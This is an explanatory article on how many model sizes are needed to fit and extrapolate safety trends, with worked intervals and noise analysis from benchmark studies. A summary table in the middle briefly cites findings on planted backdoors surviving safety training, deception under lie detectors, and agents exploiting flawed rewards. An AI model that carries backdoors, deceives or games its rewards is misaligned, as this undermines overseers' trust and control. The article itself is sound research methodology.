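# How many model sizes are needed to fit and extrapolate a safety trend

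## What it means to fit a safety trend across model sizes

A safety trend is a relation between a language model's size and a measured property that bears on its safety, such as how often it answers harmful requests or agrees with a user's false beliefs. Size means the number of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training, so a 7B model has seven billion of them. Developers often release a model in several sizes at once, and safety researchers compare these sizes to see whether a problem gets worse or better as models grow. They measure the property at each size, plot it against size and fit a curve to the points. They often have only three or four sizes to compare, and rarely more than ten, which limits what they can conclude from the curve.

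### Families, points and seeds

A model family is a group of models that share an architecture, training data and a training recipe, and differ mainly in size. *Pythia* (2023) introduced the cleanest public example, a suite of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order.

Researchers usually measure small models because the large one is expensive to study or does not exist yet. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) gives the example of safety probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to flag, for example, a harmful request. Each new model needs its own probe and fresh labels, and nobody knows beforehand how well that probe will work. If probe error follows a regular curve in model size, a safety team can fit the curve on small models and estimate the error on the next one before collecting any labels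 for it. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) covers four Pythia sizes from 410M to 12B, cites practical constraints for stopping there, and suggests that the trend gives some insight into how larger models might behave.

Each point on such a plot depends on a model, a set of test items, a scoring rule and random seeds, and changing any of these can move the point. Wu and Wei plot seven points for Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 0.5B to 72B. For each one, they took the released model at that size, trained a probe on a million labelled statements to tell true from false, and scored it on a fixed test set of 36,000 examples. They trained the probe with three random seeds and averaged the errors. Their error is 1 minus AUROC, where AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing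 gives an error of 0.5.

A seed is the random number that fixes the chance parts of a training run. A pretraining seed sets the model's initial weights and the order of its data. A fine-tuning or probe seed fixes the chance parts of a later, much cheaper run on the finished model. Wu and Wei's three seeds therefore show how much the probe varies, but not how different a second 7B model would be if Qwen trained one from scratch, because the plot includes only one such model. Few groups can afford to repeat pretraining to measure that difference. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to the Pythia suite to reach ten seeds at each of five sizes, and *Signal and Noise* (2025) used twenty 1B models, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Most open families have only one pretraining run at each size. More prompts or probe seeds at 7B make the measurement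 at that size more precise, but they don't add another model size to the trend.

### Reading a straight line on logarithmic axes

Model sizes differ by large factors, so researchers usually plot them on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. A factor of ten is a decade: the step from 1B to 10B takes up as much room as the step from 10B to 100B. When the measured quantity also goes on a logarithmic axis, one kind of relation becomes a straight line. This is the power law,

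y = a N^b, or equivalently log y = log a + b log N,

where N is the size, y the measured quantity, and a and b are constants that the researcher fits. The exponent b is the slope of the line.

In an invented model family, the 1B model gives an unsafe answer to 2% of harmful prompts, the 10B model to 4% and the 100B model to 8%. The failure rate doubles with each tenfold increase in size, so the slope is log10(2) = 0.30. Doubling the size multiplies the rate by 2^0.30, or about 1.23. A slope of zero would mean the rate doesn't change with size, and a negative slope would mean it falls. Wu and Wei's seven points have a slope of −0.22. Probe error falls from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B, and each tenfold increase in size multiplies it by about 0.60.

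Real measurements rarely fall exactly on a line. Suppose the three invented models had come out at 2.2%, 3.6% and 8.4%. The best-fitting line through the logarithms now has a slope of 0.29 and passes through about 2.1%, 4.1% and 7.9%. The residual scatter, σ, is the standard deviation of the points around the fitted line. In natural-log units, a σ of 0.1 means roughly 10%. Here σ is 0.14, so a typical point lies about 15% off the line. With three points and two fitted constants, only one degree of freedom is left for estimating σ. Some of the scatter comes from the choice of prompts and seeds, and the rest may arise because the true relation is not a straight line.

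### A direction, a flat line and a forecast

Researchers draw three different conclusions from plots like these, and data that support one of them can be far too thin for another.

The most modest conclusion is that a problem grows or shrinks with model size. To support it, the data must rule out a slope of zero and slopes of the opposite sign. Papers often assert a direction from two sizes. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of models that take both images and text, reports that the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-VL drops from 54.79 to 38.21 between the 3B and the 7B model, and presents this as support for a trend with scale. The difference is large, but another pair of models can show the opposite direction. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares the larger Pro and smaller Flash versions of Google's Gemini for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The Pro model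 scored worse in generation 2.5 (1.94 against 1.71) but slightly better in generation 3.0 (1.46 against 1.53). Both differences were significant at p < 0.001. The test ran over thousands of scored responses, so it shows that the two models in each pair differ, but it cannot show that size is the reason or that a third size would continue the pattern.

To claim that a property is flat, a researcher has to say in advance how steep a slope would still count as flat, and then show that the data exclude anything steeper. Failing to detect a slope is not enough, since three noisy points will fail to show almost any slope. If the plausible slopes run from −0.3 to 0.5, they include both no change and the doubling per decade in the invented example. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) describes safety awareness as "nearly flat" with size across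 18 open models that plan actions for physical agents. Yet the slope for awareness, as a fraction of the slope for planning ability, is 0.17, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.34. The interval excludes zero, so awareness does rise with size, though much more slowly than planning ability. Whether that rise counts as flat depends on the threshold chosen.

The third conclusion is a forecast for a larger model. If the invented trend continues, a model of a trillion parameters will fail on 16% of harmful prompts. This forecast requires a fairly precise estimate of the slope, not just its sign. Slopes of 0.2 and 0.4 both mean that the problem grows, but starting from 8% at 100B, they give 13% and 20% at a trillion. The forecast also assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the largest measured size, which no point inside the range can guarantee. Wu and Wei tested their own law on such forecasts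 by fitting it to the smaller models of a family and recording the prediction for each larger model before measuring it.

### The assumption that only size changes

All three conclusions assume that models of every size were trained with the same recipe. If the larger models also had more training data or a different kind of safety training, the plot cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of size, a problem statisticians call confounding.

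Many model families that look like a size series don't fully meet this condition. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B models were trained on 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion tokens (word fragments) respectively, and the 1B model lacks the image encoder that the other three have. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) reports that Gemma 3's safety score on new adversarial prompts falls from 93.8% at 1B to 85.5% at 27B. Size, the sevenfold difference in training data and image training are all possible causes.

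The Qwen3 models differ in their training after pretraining. Qwen (2025) put its flagship models through a four-stage process but made the five smaller dense models, 0.6B to 14B, by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. (A dense model uses all its parameters on every token.) The sixth dense model, at 32B, was one of the teachers. If refusal rates were plotted across these six released chat models, a jump at 32B could therefore come from the different training method rather than the larger size.

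Larger models can also influence smaller ones through training data. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found smaller differences in robustness between sizes in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. They attribute this partly to the narrower range of Qwen2.5 sizes they tested, but they also suspect that Qwen2.5's pretraining data contributed, because larger models had generated much of it.

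The usual remedy is to start from base checkpoints, the models as they stand after pretraining, and apply one safety procedure identically at every size. Canale (2026) recommends this in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*. He adds that for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, earlier work found that procedure and data matter more than size. Starting from base checkpoints removes differences in post-training but not in pretraining. Even in Pythia, where every model trained with the same recipe on about 300 billion tokens, the small models trained far longer relative to their size, with roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter for the 70M model and 25 for the 12B model. Canale therefore advises plotting a trend against training compute and a capability score as well as against parameters.

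### Why the number of sizes matters

Canale's single-author preprint surveys what researchers have concluded about safety and scale, and also reports two preregistered measurements. The table below summarizes six of its seven risk categories.

| Risk | Worse in larger models | Better in larger models | Flat or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and other attacks | Jailbreaks built from many examples need fewer of them | Models trained on human feedback are harder for testers to break, 2.7B–52B | No correlation with size within families, 7B–70B |
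| Poisoned training data | More susceptible, 1.5B–72B | None listed | Fragile, with no reported size trend |
| Sycophancy | More sycophantic, in one series up to 540B | Fewer shortcuts from language alone, 7B–72B | Common across assistants |
| Truthfulness and calibration | Largest pretrained models least truthful | Stated confidence matches accuracy better | Accuracy rises, honesty does not |
| Deception and hidden behaviours | Planted backdoors survive safety training best in the largest models | Less undetected deception under a lie detector, 1B–405B | None listed |
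| Exploiting a flawed reward | More capable agents often do so | A 6.9B model over-optimizes less than a 1B model | Weak dependence on size, from two sizes |

Canale takes the disagreement as a sign that "alignment" is several properties, each with its own trend. Some evidence supports this. In one preprint that the survey cites, reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7% between Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 72B, while visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. Both measurements used the same models, so a difference in recipe cannot explain the opposite trends. Howe and colleagues likewise found that the effect of size on robustness depended on the task, even within Pythia.

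But Canale also notes that most of the comparisons involve two to five sizes within one family. With so few points, chance or a change in the training recipe can produce a slope of either sign. This may explain many of the entries, so we can't tell from the table alone which disagreements are real. Howe and colleagues make the same complaint about an earlier red-teaming study, writing that its three model sizes make it difficult to identify a clear trend.

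Researchers seldom choose to have so few sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, observe that most groups cannot afford to train their own series, and that developers train open models at only three to five scales, too few for reliable scaling predictions. It is also hard to use a slope from another family, because slopes differ between families and between benchmarks. In Wu and Wei's results, doubling the size multiplies probe error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 in Ministral-3, which correspond to slopes of about −0.40 and −0.10. Ruan and colleagues instead pool about 100 public models from many families on a shared scale of general capability. This works to the extent that the property of interest follows general capability, which is a further assumption for a safety property.

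Recent model families still offer few sizes, and those sizes span short ranges. Qwen2.5 has seven sizes, but the newer families in Wu and Wei supplied fewer dense models: four each for Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, three for Ministral-3 and two for OLMo-3. The Qwen3.5 models run from 0.8B to 9B, about a tenfold range, and the Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 models each span a factor of about 4.6. Some research suites have longer series. *Signal and Noise* uses one with nine sizes spanning a factor of about 300, but it runs from 4 million to 1.3 billion parameters, far below the size of the models whose safety is usually in question.

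## How the number of sizes limits what a slope can show

Researchers usually estimate a trend from a handful of model sizes by fitting a least-squares line, the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. The fit gives a slope, from which they can also calculate an uncertainty interval. With three or four sizes, the interval is often so wide that the slope means little without it.

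### A line through four Gemma models

The Gemma 3 scores from SSP-Bench are a good example because Deniz and colleagues draw a definite conclusion from them. Their safety test has 1,768 adversarial prompts. About half come from documented incidents, and the rest are reworded versions with the same harmful intent. A second language model judges whether each answer is safe. The unsafe rate was 6.22% at 1B, 8.64% at 4B, 15.56% at 12B and 14.48% at 27B. Deniz and colleagues call this "inverse scaling" (larger models do worse) and describe the trend as "largely monotonic". The slope and interval below are calculations from their four rates.

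Both axes are logarithmic, so the calculation starts from natural logarithms: x for the size and y for the unsafe rate. The slope is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Sxx, with Sxx = Σ(x − x̄)²,

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the four models. Sxx measures how widely the sizes spread along the axis. For Gemma 3 the numerator is 1.77 and Sxx is 6.12, so the slope is 0.29. Along that line the unsafe rate almost doubles with each tenfold increase in size.

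| Model | ln size (billions) | Unsafe rate | Rate on the fitted line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0 | 6.22% | 6.24% | 0% |
| 4B | 1.39 | 8.64% | 9.33% | −7% |
| 12B | 2.48 | 15.56% | 12.82% | +21% |
| 27B | 3.30 | 14.48% | 16.22% | −11% |

The gaps in the last column show how far the points scatter. We estimate σ by squaring the four gaps in log units, adding them, dividing by the degrees of freedom (four points minus two fitted constants) and taking the square root. This estimate, s, is 0.17. Dividing s by √Sxx gives the standard error of the slope, 0.068. This is roughly how far a slope fitted to four new points with the same scatter would fall from the true slope.

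The last step is to multiply the standard error by a number from Student's t distribution, which accounts for s being only an estimate. With two degrees of freedom, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30. The half-width is therefore 0.29, and the interval runs from −0.002 to 0.58. The p-value is 0.0505.

So the four rates are borderline evidence that unsafe answers increase with size in this family, and they give very little information about how fast. The interval runs from no change to nearly a quadrupling of the rate for each tenfold increase in size. Any forecast for a larger Gemma would carry that uncertainty. The interval also depends on the assumption that the models differ only in size, which isn't true of Gemma 3.

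The data give much better support to a narrower claim, that the 27B model is less safe than the 1B model. The 27B model gave about 256 unsafe answers and the 1B model about 110, a gap far too large to explain by chance in the choice of prompts. Deniz and colleagues also read some of the answers and found that the larger model tended to open with an ethical disclaimer and then deliver the harmful content in full. This is useful evidence about how the 27B model fails, and it doesn't depend on a slope. However, a table comparing two judges lists the 27B model as only 13.5% safe, while the rest of the paper reports 85.5%, the figure used in the calculation above. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

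Leaving out one model at a time shows how fragile the fit is. Without the 27B model, the slope is 0.36 and its interval runs from −0.71 to 1.44. Without the 12B model, the slope is 0.26 and the interval runs only from 0.14 to 0.38, so discarding a quarter of the data seems to turn a borderline result into a clear one. The interval is narrow because the other three models lie almost exactly on a line, with an s of 0.02. But with one degree of freedom, s rests on a single independent deviation, which is often small by luck. If the true scatter were 0.17, three points would give an s this small about one time in ten.

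### What another size buys

For sizes at equal steps on the logarithmic axis, the same arithmetic reduces to a formula that Canale gives. With m sizes over R decades, the half-width of the 95% interval is

t(m−2) σ / √Sxx, with Sxx = (R ln 10)² m(m+1) / [12(m−1)],

where t(m−2) is the multiplier for m − 2 degrees of freedom. The Gemma sizes are not quite evenly spaced, but putting their 1.43 decades and their s of 0.17 into the formula also gives 0.29. The table below works it out for a range of two decades, such as 1B to 100B. Its last column gives the largest scatter that still pins the slope down to ±0.1.

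| Sizes | t multiplier | √Sxx | Half-width of the slope | Scatter allowed for ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.71 | 3.26 | 3.90σ | 0.026 |
| 4 | 4.30 | 3.43 | 1.25σ | 0.080 |
| 5 | 3.18 | 3.64 | 0.87σ | 0.11 |
| 7 | 2.57 | 4.06 | 0.63σ | 0.16 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 4.65 | 0.50σ | 0.20 |

Going from three sizes to five narrows the interval by a factor of about 4.5. Almost all of this narrowing comes from the t multiplier, which falls by a factor of 4. The spread term √Sxx grows by only 12%, because the new sizes lie between the existing endpoints. Adding sizes beyond five helps less, and doubling from five to ten narrows the interval by a factor of less than 1.8.

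The multiplier is so large for three sizes because s is unreliable. In 90% of samples from three sizes, s falls between 0.06σ and 1.96σ, a thirtyfold range. For five sizes the range is 0.34σ to 1.61σ, and for ten it is 0.58σ to 1.39σ. A 95% interval has to be wide enough to allow for samples in which s is far too small.

Some analysts skip this correction and multiply the standard error by 1.96, the value for large samples. The resulting nominal 95% interval contains the true slope only 70% of the time with three sizes, 81% with four and 86% with five. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) follows the better practice of taking the multiplier from Student's t with n − p degrees of freedom, where n is the number of points and p the number of fitted constants.

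Each constant in a fitted curve uses up a degree of freedom. A curve that levels off at a floor needs a third constant, so with five sizes the multiplier rises from 3.18 to 4.30, the same as for a straight line through four sizes. The extra constant can be very hard to estimate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) fitted curves with a floor to independent sets of 128 training runs, all at the same four sizes between 4M and 34M parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged when extended to larger models.

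Canale's reanalysis of public data from Howe and colleagues gives one example of the scatter a safety researcher should expect. The data cover Pythia classifiers that had gone through adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples that an attacker has altered to fool it. For each model, Canale recorded how much computation it took to bring the attacker's success rate down to 10%. A fit to eight sizes over 2.5 decades gave a slope of 0.60, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.78. The residual scatter was 0.59, so a typical run missed the line by a factor of about 1.8. With that much scatter, five sizes over two decades would leave the slope uncertain by ±0.52.

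In the same data, the slope stays between 0.55 and 0.66 when Canale removes any one of the eight sizes. On the four smallest sizes alone it is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. He had good reason to look at those four separately, because the larger models trained for fewer rounds and only the four smallest shared a recipe. That comparison is cleaner, but four sizes are too few here to settle even the sign of the slope. This problem is common, since restricting a family to models that differ only in size often removes a good part of it.

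Canale's main interval is also based on sixteen runs, two seeds at each of eight sizes. If only the sizes counted as independent points, the formula with the same scatter would give about ±0.27 instead of his ±0.18. Which figure is more accurate depends on how much of the scatter comes from the seeds rather than the sizes.

### How often noise passes for a trend

Many papers report that the numbers rise with each increase in model size, or that the points lie close to a line, without fitting one. Both patterns occur surprisingly often when size has no effect.

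If size makes no difference, all m! orderings of m measured values are equally likely (m! = m × (m−1) × … × 1). Only two of them are perfect trends, one rising and one falling, so the chance of a perfect trend is 2/m!. That is 1 in 3 for three sizes, 1 in 12 for four and 1 in 60 for five. A test based on order alone therefore can't reach the usual two-sided 5% level with four sizes, even if the trend is perfect. It needs at least five, and with exactly five the trend must be perfect, because one swap between neighbouring values raises the probability to 1 in 12. Six sizes are enough to allow one such swap.

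The Gemma rates rise twice and then dip slightly, so they are one swap away from a perfect order. Four values with no underlying trend would come at least that close to a perfect rising or falling order one time in three. The order alone is therefore hardly any evidence that the trend is "largely monotonic", and any support for the trend comes from the size of the differences.

A close fit to a line is no safer a guide. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the logged values that the line accounts for, which is 0.90 for Gemma 3. A line has two adjustable constants, so it can fit three points closely even when there is no trend. If the values are Gaussian noise, R² exceeds 0.9 in 20% of cases with three sizes, 5% with four and 1.4% with five.

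SSP-Bench also tested three dense Qwen3.5 models, whose unsafe rates fell from 1.41% at 4B to 1.30% at 9B and 0.90% at 27B. The fitted slope is −0.24, with an R² of 0.93, but its 95% interval runs from −1.08 to 0.59. Because that interval contains zero, the three rates don't establish that Qwen3.5 grows safer with size, and Deniz and colleagues don't claim that it does. The interval also contains the Gemma slope of 0.29. So although the fitted unsafe rate rises with size in Gemma and falls in Qwen3.5, these data can't establish that the two families differ in how their safety changes with size.

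These odds apply to one metric chosen in advance. Safety papers usually have several, such as refusal rates, attack success under different attacks, scores by type of harm, and verdicts from two judges. The next table gives the chance that trendless data look like a trend on a single metric and on at least one of ten, assuming the ten vary independently.

| Sizes | Perfect order, one metric | Perfect order, best of ten | R² above 0.9, one metric | R² above 0.9, best of ten |
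|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 98% | 20% | 90% |
| 4 | 8.3% | 58% | 5.1% | 41% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 15% | 1.4% | 13% |
| 7 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

If a researcher tests ten metrics at three model sizes and reports only the best-looking plot, that plot will almost certainly show a metric that rises or falls with every increase in size, even if none of the metrics depends on size. With five sizes, the chance of such a spurious perfect order is still about 1 in 6. With seven, it is small, at least for ten metrics.

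Real metrics are rarely independent, since they come from the same few models. If the 12B model of a family is unusually cautious for reasons unrelated to its size, most of its safety scores will shift together. This correlation makes it less likely that at least one metric will show a trend by chance, but when one does, several others probably will too. Five plots with the same slope over the same four models may therefore all reflect a quirk in one model rather than provide five separate confirmations of a trend.

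The simplest protection is to name the main metric before looking at the results. Otherwise, a researcher can divide the 5% threshold by the number of metrics, which is called the Bonferroni correction. With ten metrics, each test then has to reach 0.5%. That raises the multiplier for five sizes from 3.18 to 7.45, and the half-width over two decades from 0.87σ to 2.05σ. For three sizes the multiplier becomes 127, which rules out nearly any claim. A test based on order would need six sizes in perfect sequence.

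Deniz and colleagues had four measures for each Gemma model, and the measures change differently with size. As size rises, the share of factual answers free of invented claims climbs steadily from 46.4% to 85.6%, and compliance with harmless requests goes from 96.3% to 99.7%. The share of attempts to extract personal data that the model resists has no clear order, going from 29.8% to 23.9%, 37.5% and 25.4%. Only the safety trend appears in the abstract. If the four measures were independent noise, at least one would fit a trend as closely as the safety measure does about 19% of the time. The safety result may still be right, and the disclaimers in the larger model's answers are a reason to take it seriously, but a borderline p-value is weaker evidence when it belongs to one of four measures.

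### Two sizes

With two sizes, none of the tools above work. Any two points lie exactly on a line, so R² is always 1, and they are always in perfect order. No degrees of freedom remain for estimating the scatter, so the fit cannot give an interval for the slope.

A comparison of only two sizes can still give a very low p-value. *The Granularity Gap* scored 8,830 responses from eight Gemini variants on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is worse. Pro was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash in generation 2.5 and slightly less so in generation 3.0, and both differences were highly significant. A separate test of whether the gap changed between generations also gave a p-value below 0.001.

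The p-values are based on the number of responses, not the number of models. The audit provides only two observations about the effect of size, the differences of +0.23 and −0.06 points between Pro and Flash. If these were independent draws from a general effect of moving from Flash to Pro, the average effect would be 0.085 points, with a 95% interval of ±1.84 points on a scale that spans four points.

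Other figures in the audit suggest that something besides size affects the scores. The generation 3.0 score for Pro pools two variants, Pro Preview at 1.42 and Pro Low at 1.50, and the 0.08 difference between them is larger than the gap between Pro and Flash. The comparison also leaves out a smaller generation 2.5 model, Flash-Lite. On prompts that fish for praise, with no protective instructions, Flash-Lite scored 3.88, Flash 3.66 and Pro 4.15. Sycophancy fell from Flash-Lite to Flash and rose from Flash to Pro, so a comparison of only two sizes could suggest either trend.

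However, two sizes are enough to refute a universal claim. Generation 3.0, for example, counts against the claim that the larger model in a generation is always more sycophantic. A counterexample needs only a reliable difference between two models, which thousands of scored responses can establish.

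## Noise at each size: prompts, seeds and tuning

The residual scatter, σ, sets the width of every interval in the last section. It combines several kinds of variation, and each is reduced in a different way, so a researcher who doesn't know which kind is largest can easily spend the budget on the wrong one.

### Four sources of scatter

Suppose a researcher takes a pretrained model, fine-tunes it to refuse harmful requests and measures how often it still fails. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of that point around the line is roughly

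τ² + σ_pre²/P + σ_ft²/(PF) + (1 − p)/(pn).

Here P is the number of pretraining runs at that size, F the number of fine-tuning runs from each, n the number of prompts and p the failure rate. A new pretraining seed typically moves the result by σ_pre, and a new fine-tuning seed by σ_ft. The remaining term, τ, is the lack of fit, or how far the true value at that size lies from the fitted line. Adding prompts or seeds does not reduce τ. Only a better curve removes it, though adding sizes helps to average it out.

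For a failure rate of 20% on 1,000 prompts, the last term gives a relative error of √(0.8/200), or about 6%. If changing the seed adds a relative error of 20%, the total relative error for one run is √(0.06² + 0.20²), or about 21%. The table shows how additional resources would change this error, ignoring lack of fit.

| Design at one size | Total error if fine-tuning causes the seed variation | Total error if pretraining causes it |
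|---|---|---|
| One run, 1,000 prompts | 21% | 21% |
| One run, 10,000 prompts | 20% | 20% |
| One pretrained model, three fine-tuning runs | 13% | 21% |
| Three pretrained models, one fine-tuning run each | 13% | 13% |

Using ten times as many prompts barely helps, because prompts are not the main source of noise. Using three fine-tuning seeds helps a lot if the variation arises in fine-tuning, but hardly at all if it arises in pretraining.

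Prompt sampling is the largest source of noise when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1%, the same 1,000 prompts give a relative error of 31%. The Qwen3.5 27B model in SSP-Bench was unsafe on 0.90% of prompts, which is about 16 unsafe answers and a relative error of 25%. Using the same prompts at every size also helps, because a sample with unusually hard prompts will tend to raise every model's failure rate, which shifts the whole line upwards and has less effect on its slope.

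### Thousands of prompts on four models

In statistics, pseudoreplication means treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from independent units. For a claim about model size, the unit is the model, so testing four models on thousands of prompts still gives only four data points.

With 1,768 prompts per model, prompt sampling gives each of the four Gemma 3 rates a relative error of 5.5% to 9%. A bootstrap over prompts recomputes the slope on many randomly redrawn sets of prompts. For these rates it would give a 95% interval of about 0.23 to 0.35, which looks like firm evidence of a rise. The interval based on the four points ran from −0.002 to 0.58, nearly five times as wide. The bootstrap interval covers only how the slope would vary if the same four models answered other prompts of the same kind, not how it would change if Google retrained those models or trained four other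 sizes.

Prompt sampling accounts for less than a fifth of the variance around the Gemma line. With unlimited prompts, the estimated scatter would fall from 0.17 to about 0.15, and the half-width of the interval from 0.29 to 0.26. The rates lie too far from any straight line for prompt noise alone to explain the gaps (p ≈ 0.0002). The pretraining seed, a bend in the true curve or differences in training data must have contributed, but one run per size isn't enough to separate their effects.

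When there are several seeds at each size, the simplest sound analysis is to average the logged results at each size and fit the line to the averages. Five sizes with three seeds each then give five points and three degrees of freedom, however many runs went into them. A mixed model does much the same in one step. It describes run j at size i as

y_ij = a + b x_i + u_i + e_ij,

where u_i is a random effect for the size, a deviation that all runs at that size share, and e_ij is the seed noise of the single run. This is useful when some sizes have more seeds than others. With four or five sizes, though, the software can easily estimate the variance of u_i as zero, and then it treats every run as an independent point after all. Averaging by size avoids that trap.

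A more elaborate bootstrap doesn't solve the problem either. Redrawing seeds as well as prompts widens the band but still doesn't account for lack of fit. Redrawing the sizes works badly with so few, because with four sizes about a third of the redrawn sets contain only one or two different sizes.

The same question arises for Canale's robustness slope, which came from two runs at each of eight Pythia sizes. The original Pythia suite has only one pretraining run at each size, so the two runs at a size could differ only in their training after that. If one pretrained model was unusually fragile, both of its runs started with that fragility. The wider interval for the slope, which treats each size as one point, is therefore safer.

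### How much a new seed changes the result

Pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token, varies little between seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained sets of five 300M models on 200 million tokens. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the weights changed and 0.0072 when only the order changed. If the variances from the two sources added up, changing both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Following earlier work, the paper explains this by arguing that a small disturbance early in training is enough to produce most of the variation. Five runs give only a rough standard deviation, so the three figures may not differ, but they suggest that fixing one source of randomness won't remove half the noise.

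Benchmark scores are less stable, especially on individual tests. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) measured the benefit of training a model on an artificial task before ordinary pretraining, with three seeds for each approach. Without the artificial task, the average over downstream tests was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The benefit varied less, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the baseline scores spanned 1.6 points and the benefit ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single seed could have shown either a gain or a loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3B-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds and found that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the initial weights changed and the data order did not. HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, was relatively stable.

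Fine-tuning also adds variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared training recipes that used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. It first treated differences between single runs as effects of the recipe, then repeated one recipe, changing only the seed. The variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points that a 1,000-item test implies. The worked example above, in which seeds add about three times as much error as prompts, is therefore plausible.

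*PolyPythias* is the most systematic measurement of seed noise across sizes. Its ten runs per size, from 14M to 410M parameters, differ in both initial weights and batch composition. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds. On the four tasks where all the models beat chance, the researchers flagged any run whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size. They found just two such runs, both at 410M, and these were also the only runs with sudden spikes in training loss.

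Having only two bad runs in fifty is reassuring about pretraining in general, but less so for a trend with one run per size. Both bad runs were at the largest size, 410M, where they made up a fifth of the runs and where a single point strongly affects the slope. They also did badly across tasks. If the four tasks were independent, the average of their standardized accuracies would have a variance of about 0.25, but at 410M the variance was 0.98, close to the maximum. An unlucky run can therefore shift several metrics together.

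Stable averages can also hide large differences in individual answers. The researchers compared each run's answers with those of seed 0 using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. By the end of training, κ was only about 0.5 on the two tasks they highlight, so two runs with nearly the same accuracy often got different questions right. If the same happened in a safety test, the overall failure rate would carry over to a new run better than the list of prompts that cause failures. The gender-bias scores also varied widely across seeds. The researchers suspect this reflects unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences in bias, in which case more and better test items would help.

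### When runs split into two groups

In the examples so far, results from different seeds varied like ordinary noise around an average, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found cases where the average describes hardly any of the runs. They trained small models from scratch to add numbers, with 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As models grew, the share of successful runs and the accuracy of those runs rose gradually, but the most common outcome jumped abruptly from failure to success.

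With only one run per size, this gradual change can look very different depending on the seed. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found one seed that gave a sudden breakthrough and another that gave a nearly straight line, with the same data and settings. Because the same seed produces unrelated initial weights at different sizes, the runs in each curve are separate random draws even though they share a seed number.

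If the chance of success rises steadily across five successive sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, a plot with one run at each size will show a single clean jump from failure to success 57% of the time. The jump can fall between any two neighbouring sizes. In another 41% of cases, a smaller model succeeds where a larger one fails, which looks like a reversal of the trend. A few repeats at one size may not reveal that some runs succeed and others fail. If half of all runs succeed, three seeds will all succeed or all fail a quarter of the time. If 80% succeed, this happens about half the time.

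Zhao and colleagues also looked for splits in language models. Training many from scratch was too expensive, so they took Qwen2.5 models, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training. They did this 80 times at each size, using news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions in the style of the MMLU exam. The 0.5B runs split into a group that scored near 0% because it couldn't produce answers in the required format, and a group that scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5B runs all scored around or above 25%. The groups differed mostly in whether they had learned the format, and resetting two layers varies a model less than a new pretraining run would, so the experiment doesn't show how often released models would split this way.

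Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they used a continuous measure of loss on the test questions, and a statistical test rejected a single group (p < 0.001). This suggests that the split doesn't arise only because accuracy scores nearly correct answers as wrong. The loss on the training text formed one smooth group, so monitoring it would not have revealed the split. None of these tasks measured safety, but a behaviour that a model either picks up or doesn't, such as refusing a certain kind of request, could plausibly split in the same way.

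### Whether noise shrinks with size

If large models vary less between seeds than small ones, their points deserve more weight in the fit. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) provides some evidence that they vary less. It compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. After an early phase in which the models' predictions diverged, those of larger models converged again faster, while those of the smaller models never did.

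Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimated the rate of the decline. They pooled the predictions of several models of the same or similar size and measured how far the pool's loss fell below the average loss of its members. This difference, the spread, is zero when all members agree. Across several public model families and a set of small models they trained themselves, the spread fell with size N as N^−γ, with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the spread by 0.63 to 0.83. Because the spread behaves like a variance, the typical disagreement shrinks by only 9% to 21% for the same increase.

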